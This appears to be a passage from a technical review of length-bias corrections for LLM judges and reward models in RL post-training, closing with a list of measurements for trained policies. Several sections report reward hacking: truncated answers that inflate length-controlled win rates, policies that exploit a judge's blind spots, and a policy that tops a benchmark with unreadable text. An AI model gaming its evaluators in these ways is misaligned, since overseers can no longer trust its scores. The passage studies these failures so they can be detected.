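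KLCF needs a list for every question. Preparing the lists and training its checking models took about 20 hours on four H100 GPUs. Computing rewards then took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for checking every claim against retrieved evidence, so the time saved exceeds the preparation time after about 78 steps. Li and colleagues describe the lists as reusable across model sizes, but they built separate ones for their 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, since each list reflects a particular model's knowledge.

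How well a list works also depends on the grader. Ryu and colleagues compared five candidate graders with the majority verdict of three frontier models. The grader they chose correlated with that verdict at 0.70 on factual correctness but only 0.53 on necessity.

If the list omits a useful fact, KLCF's recall score gives no credit for including it. FORK can count the fact as unnecessary and lower the reward, just as it would for padding.

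## Correcting for length and checking the trained model

Many trainers keep a win-rate reward and try to remove the judge's length preference from it. Researchers designed most of these corrections to stop answers from becoming too long. Wang and colleagues' policy instead produced answers that were too short, so whether a correction favors shorter or longer answers matters as much as its strength.

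### Predicting the verdict at equal length

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to a set of requests with GPT-4 Turbo's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rates would be if both answers always had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a win from a sum of terms:

chance of a win = logistic(model term + length term + request term)

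The model term measures how good the model is overall, and the request term measures how hard each request is for the baseline. The length term is a fitted coefficient times the difference in length, scaled so that a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero, recalculated the chance of a win for each request and averaged the results.

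Suppose a model's term is −0.2, the request terms are zero and the length coefficient is 1. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.76 and the predicted win rate is 64%. If they are one standard deviation shorter, the length term is −0.76 and the predicted win rate is 28%. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is 45% in both cases.

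To test the method, Dubois and colleagues told several models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate, % (concise → detailed) | Length-controlled win rate, % (concise → detailed) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 64.3 | 41.9 → 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | 18.2 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 24.6 | 23.0 → 23.2 |

The instruction changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points but its controlled win rate by only 10. The controlled ranking also correlated slightly better with votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models (0.98, up from 0.94).

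However, the regression can't separate the effect of padding from the effect of useful facts in longer answers, so it removes both. Since Hu and colleagues' human raters also rarely chose concise answers, some of the win rate that such answers regain under length control is undeserved.

Dubois and colleagues showed how a model could exploit the length correction. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline response and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Penalizing large length coefficients reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A policy that refuses difficult questions could produce a similar pattern without deliberate manipulation, since its refusals are short and lose while its full answers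 do well.

### Subtracting what length explains

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the reward instead of the final win rate. They assume that a reward model's score has two parts:

reward = calibrated reward + length bias

One correction for length bias estimates the average reward at each length from a large set of scored answers, giving the most weight to answers of nearly the same length. It then subtracts the average for each answer's length from that answer's reward.

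Suppose answers of about 150 words average a reward of 2, and answers of about 300 words average 3. If a 150-word answer scores 2.6 and a 300-word answer scores 3.2, the longer one leads by 0.6. Subtracting the average reward for each answer's length leaves 0.6 and 0.2, so the shorter one leads by 0.4.

This correction adapts to the reward model's length bias. If the model gives short answers higher scores, the average score falls as length rises, so subtracting that average raises the scores of long answers relative to short ones. A fixed penalty per word lowers the scores of long answers regardless of the model's bias.

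The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length. In the example, the 300-word answers might average one point more because they contain more supported claims, and the subtraction would then remove credit they had earned. This is a serious problem for factual answers, because adding a fact usually takes more words.

Across 33 reward models, calibration raised accuracy at picking the better answer by an average of 3.11 points on the RewardBench benchmark. Huang and colleagues also used calibrated rewards to choose the preferred and rejected answers for DPO training. The resulting models had higher length-controlled win rates, but that measure leaves out most of the harm from losing useful length. The researchers did not test the method in reinforcement learning, where the policy's answers keep changing.

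Calibration also pools answers to different questions, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same question. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) warn in *One Bias After Another* that a correction that works on pooled data may not work for comparing answers to a single prompt.

Another approach is to teach the reward model to separate length from content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, retrained one on pairs with the same content at different lengths and pairs with different content at the same length. They report that the policy's answers became more concise and focused on content. In principle this preserves credit for facts, but only if the rewritten answers keep the same content. It also requires training a reward model, so it doesn't help a trainer who only prompts an existing judge.

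### Counting only comparisons of similar length

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) builds a correction into a reward based on pairwise verdicts. The policy, Qwen3-8B, is also the judge. It writes four answers to each question and compares every pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is its number of wins divided by 24, the total number of verdicts.

The correction has two parts. A win counts only if:

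0.8 < winner's length ÷ loser's length < 1.2

Each win that counts then has the weight:

weight = loser's length ÷ winner's length

If a 200-word answer beats a 220-word one, the length ratio is 0.91, so the win counts, with a weight of 220 ÷ 200 = 1.10. If the 220-word answer wins, the ratio is 1.10 and the weight is 200 ÷ 220 = 0.91. The longer answer therefore has to win about 55% of the verdicts for its weighted wins to equal the shorter answer's.

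The length limits also slightly favour shorter answers. If one answer has 200 words and the other has 245, a win for the shorter one counts because its length ratio is 0.82, but a win for the longer one doesn't because its ratio is 1.23.

Wins that don't count earn nothing, and the divisor stays at 24. This can reverse the reward for an unusually detailed answer. Suppose four answers differ in length, and the judge prefers the longer one in every comparison because it contains more useful facts:

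| Answer | Reward without the correction | Reward with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 0 | 0 |
| 210 words | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 220 words | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 300 words | 0.50 | 0 |

The 300-word answer wins every comparison, but none of its wins count because it is too long. So it falls from first place to joint last, and the policy learns to avoid answers like it.

When Ou and colleagues trained the policy to summarise news articles, the correction kept its summaries near 600 tokens, whereas without it they soon passed 1,000. The researchers compared only summary lengths between these two runs, so the correction's effect on quality is unknown.

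On AlpacaEval, training with the correction raised the raw win rate from 55.1% to 69.9% and the length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%. The length-controlled gain is about half the raw gain, even though the average answer became about 3% shorter. The regression used for length control fits a separate length coefficient for each model, so it can attribute more wins to length when a model wins mainly on requests where its answers are long. The length-controlled win rate is therefore an estimate that depends on this fit.

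### Adding a length bonus after the advantages

Because GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, a length bonus for one answer changes the advantages of all the others. Suppose four answers have quality rewards of 0.62, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.54. The mean is 0.58, so the second answer has an advantage of +0.02 before any division by the standard deviation. If the last answer is the shortest and gets a bonus of 0.12, the mean rises to 0.61. The second answer's advantage falls to −0.01, although its own reward hasn't changed, and the answer with the lowest quality reward now has the largest advantage, +0.05.

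Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often this happens. They took stored groups of answers and applied an existing method that multiplies length into the reward. The method changed the sign of 11.73% of the advantages when the rewards were finely graded, and 0.30% when the same rewards were reduced to two values. A plain win-or-lose reward is therefore fairly safe from this problem, but graded rewards based on probabilities or win counts are more exposed.

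Their own method, QGLAS, works as follows:

1. Compute the advantages from quality alone.
2. Find the average length of the answers with positive advantages.
3. Give a bonus to those that are shorter than this average, and leave every other advantage unchanged.
4. Make the bonus larger when the good answers have similar rewards and smaller when their rewards differ clearly.

QGLAS never rewards a bad answer for being short or treats a good answer as bad for being long. Weng and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B with three sources of reward. When the reward came from a language model that scored each answer alone, answers became 29% shorter and the average score over three benchmarks hardly changed, from 24.50 to 24.48. In the main test, which used a learned reward model, QGLAS kept all of the quality gain from reinforcement learning at about 32% compression, while two methods that put length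 into the reward kept about 75%.

These lengths include the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, so the answers themselves may have shrunk by much less than 30%. Weng and colleagues also didn't count supported claims. With a plain win-or-lose reward, all the winners in a group score the same, so the method would apply its full brevity bonus even if one winner was far more detailed than another.

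### When a correction pushes the wrong way

Correcting a reward model's bias toward long answers can create a bias toward short ones. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on choosing between wrong and correct answers to school maths problems. The correct answer came in a concise version of about 170 words and a padded one of about 480. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones picked it less often when it was padded, sometimes choosing a concise wrong answer instead. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers.

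In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a policy solved maths problems and received its reward from a critic, a model that estimates how good an answer is. The uncorrected reward favoured short answers, and answers became 35.2% shorter during training. Two partial corrections for this bias changed answer length by −4.2% and, at the greater strength, +12.8%. The full correction removed all of the measured bias but made answers 33.6% longer instead of keeping their length stable.

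A length penalty can also affect a model's confidence and accuracy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a fixed amount of reward per token. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy both stayed at their original levels.

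Most of these corrections would be unhelpful or harmful for a policy like Wang and colleagues', which already made fewer correct claims on most benchmarks after training.

| Correction | Where researchers tested it | Likely effect when answers are already too brief |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | Evaluation only | Hides some of the cost of missing facts |
| Post-hoc calibration | Evaluation and choosing pairs for DPO | Depends on the measured bias, but removes credit for facts that add length |
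| Retraining on matched pairs | Reward-model tests and policy training | Little harm if the pairs separate content from length |
| Fixed length penalty | Reinforcement learning | Shortens answers further |
| SERL's length limits and weights | Reinforcement learning with pairwise verdicts | Pays shorter winners more and ignores much longer ones |
| QGLAS | Reinforcement learning with scores for single answers | Favours the shorter of the good answers |

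Reversing SERL's weight so that longer winners get a higher reward would help, but it would also reward padding. If the aim is more facts, rewarding supported claims or checklist items is safer than rewarding length.

### Why a rising win rate is weak evidence

If the same judge supplies both the reward and the final win rate, the policy is tested on the same preferences it was trained to satisfy. A higher win rate then shows that the optimisation worked, but it doesn't show whether the answers improved or the policy learned to exploit the judge's errors.

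Testing the judge before training isn't enough, because the same judge can become less accurate as training changes the answers it compares. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of ordinary pairs but only 40% of pairs in which one answer ends with a summary praising the answer. If 2% of pairs contain such a summary at first, the judge is right 89% of the time. If training raises that share to 80%, the judge's accuracy falls to 50%.

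Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers, including a win rate, can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far. Making that distinction requires the trained policy's own answers. They reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none that had been reported with enough evidence to rule out these failures.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with judges that don't reason before scoring. The rewards from those judges kept rising while scores from a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, began to fall. They also found that policies trained with reasoning judges could earn favorable verdicts that the quality of their responses didn't justify.

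A benchmark with a different judge can also overrate a policy. Jia and colleagues, who developed Writing-Zero, also trained a policy with a scalar reward model, and its text became "largely unreadable". It still scored 8.87 on the public benchmark WritingBench, the highest of the nine results they report, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (8.55) and Writing-Zero (8.29). Their in-house grader, which they had trained on human preferences between answers to the same test questions, rated the scalar-trained policy well below Writing-Zero. That training probably made the grader's scores harder to inflate.

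Several unused judges are more informative than one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained a reward model called RM-NLHF to give sound reasons for its verdicts as well as correct verdicts. They then trained one 7-billion-parameter policy with it and another with a reward model that had learned from verdicts alone. Four judges that had played no part in the training compared the two policies on Arena-Hard-V2.0:

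| Judge | RM-NLHF policy wins | Other policy wins | Ties | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7% | 34.4% | 7.9% | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 37.7% | 7.4% | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 49.5% | 44.0% | 6.6% | 5.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 41.6% | 11.2% | 5.6 |

All four judges preferred the same policy, which is good evidence that it was better in some respect. But its lead was about four times as large with one judge as with another, so any single judge's result would have been a poor estimate of the size of the improvement.

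The RM-NLHF policy's answers were also shorter than the other policy's, and the paper concludes that RM-NLHF's gains came from quality, not verbosity. The gains clearly didn't come from longer answers, but shorter answers could still have helped, because recent judges tend to penalise padding. A judge can also respond to tone or formatting.

### What to measure after training

A report on training with a win-rate reward should give the following measurements for the policy before and after training, and for a run without that reward. All the measurements should use the policy's own answers to questions it hasn't trained on.

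- **Length.** The final answer and any reasoning before it need separate counts. The spread matters as well as the average, because a mixture of refusals and very long answers can have the same average as a set of medium ones.
- **Supported and unsupported claims.** These need separate counts per answer. If length rises but supported claims don't, the policy has probably learned to pad. If unsupported claims fall and supported ones hold steady, it has removed errors without losing detail.
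- **Refusals.** A policy that refuses more often will make fewer errors, so the report should give the share of refusals and the number of claims in the remaining answers. Otherwise, a model that answers fewer questions can look like one that writes shorter answers.
- **Win rate under an unused judge.** Ideally several judges from different developers compare each pair in both orders. If the win rate rises with the training judge but not with the others, the policy has probably learned that judge's particular preferences.
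- **Win rate at matched length.** The simplest version includes only pairs of similar length and states how many pairs remain. It belongs beside the raw win rate and the claim counts, since on its own it can hide the loss of useful content.
- **Human ratings.** Raters should not know which model wrote which answer, and the report should include ties. The sample also has to be large enough to rule out chance, which Jia and colleagues' human comparison of two trained policies was not.
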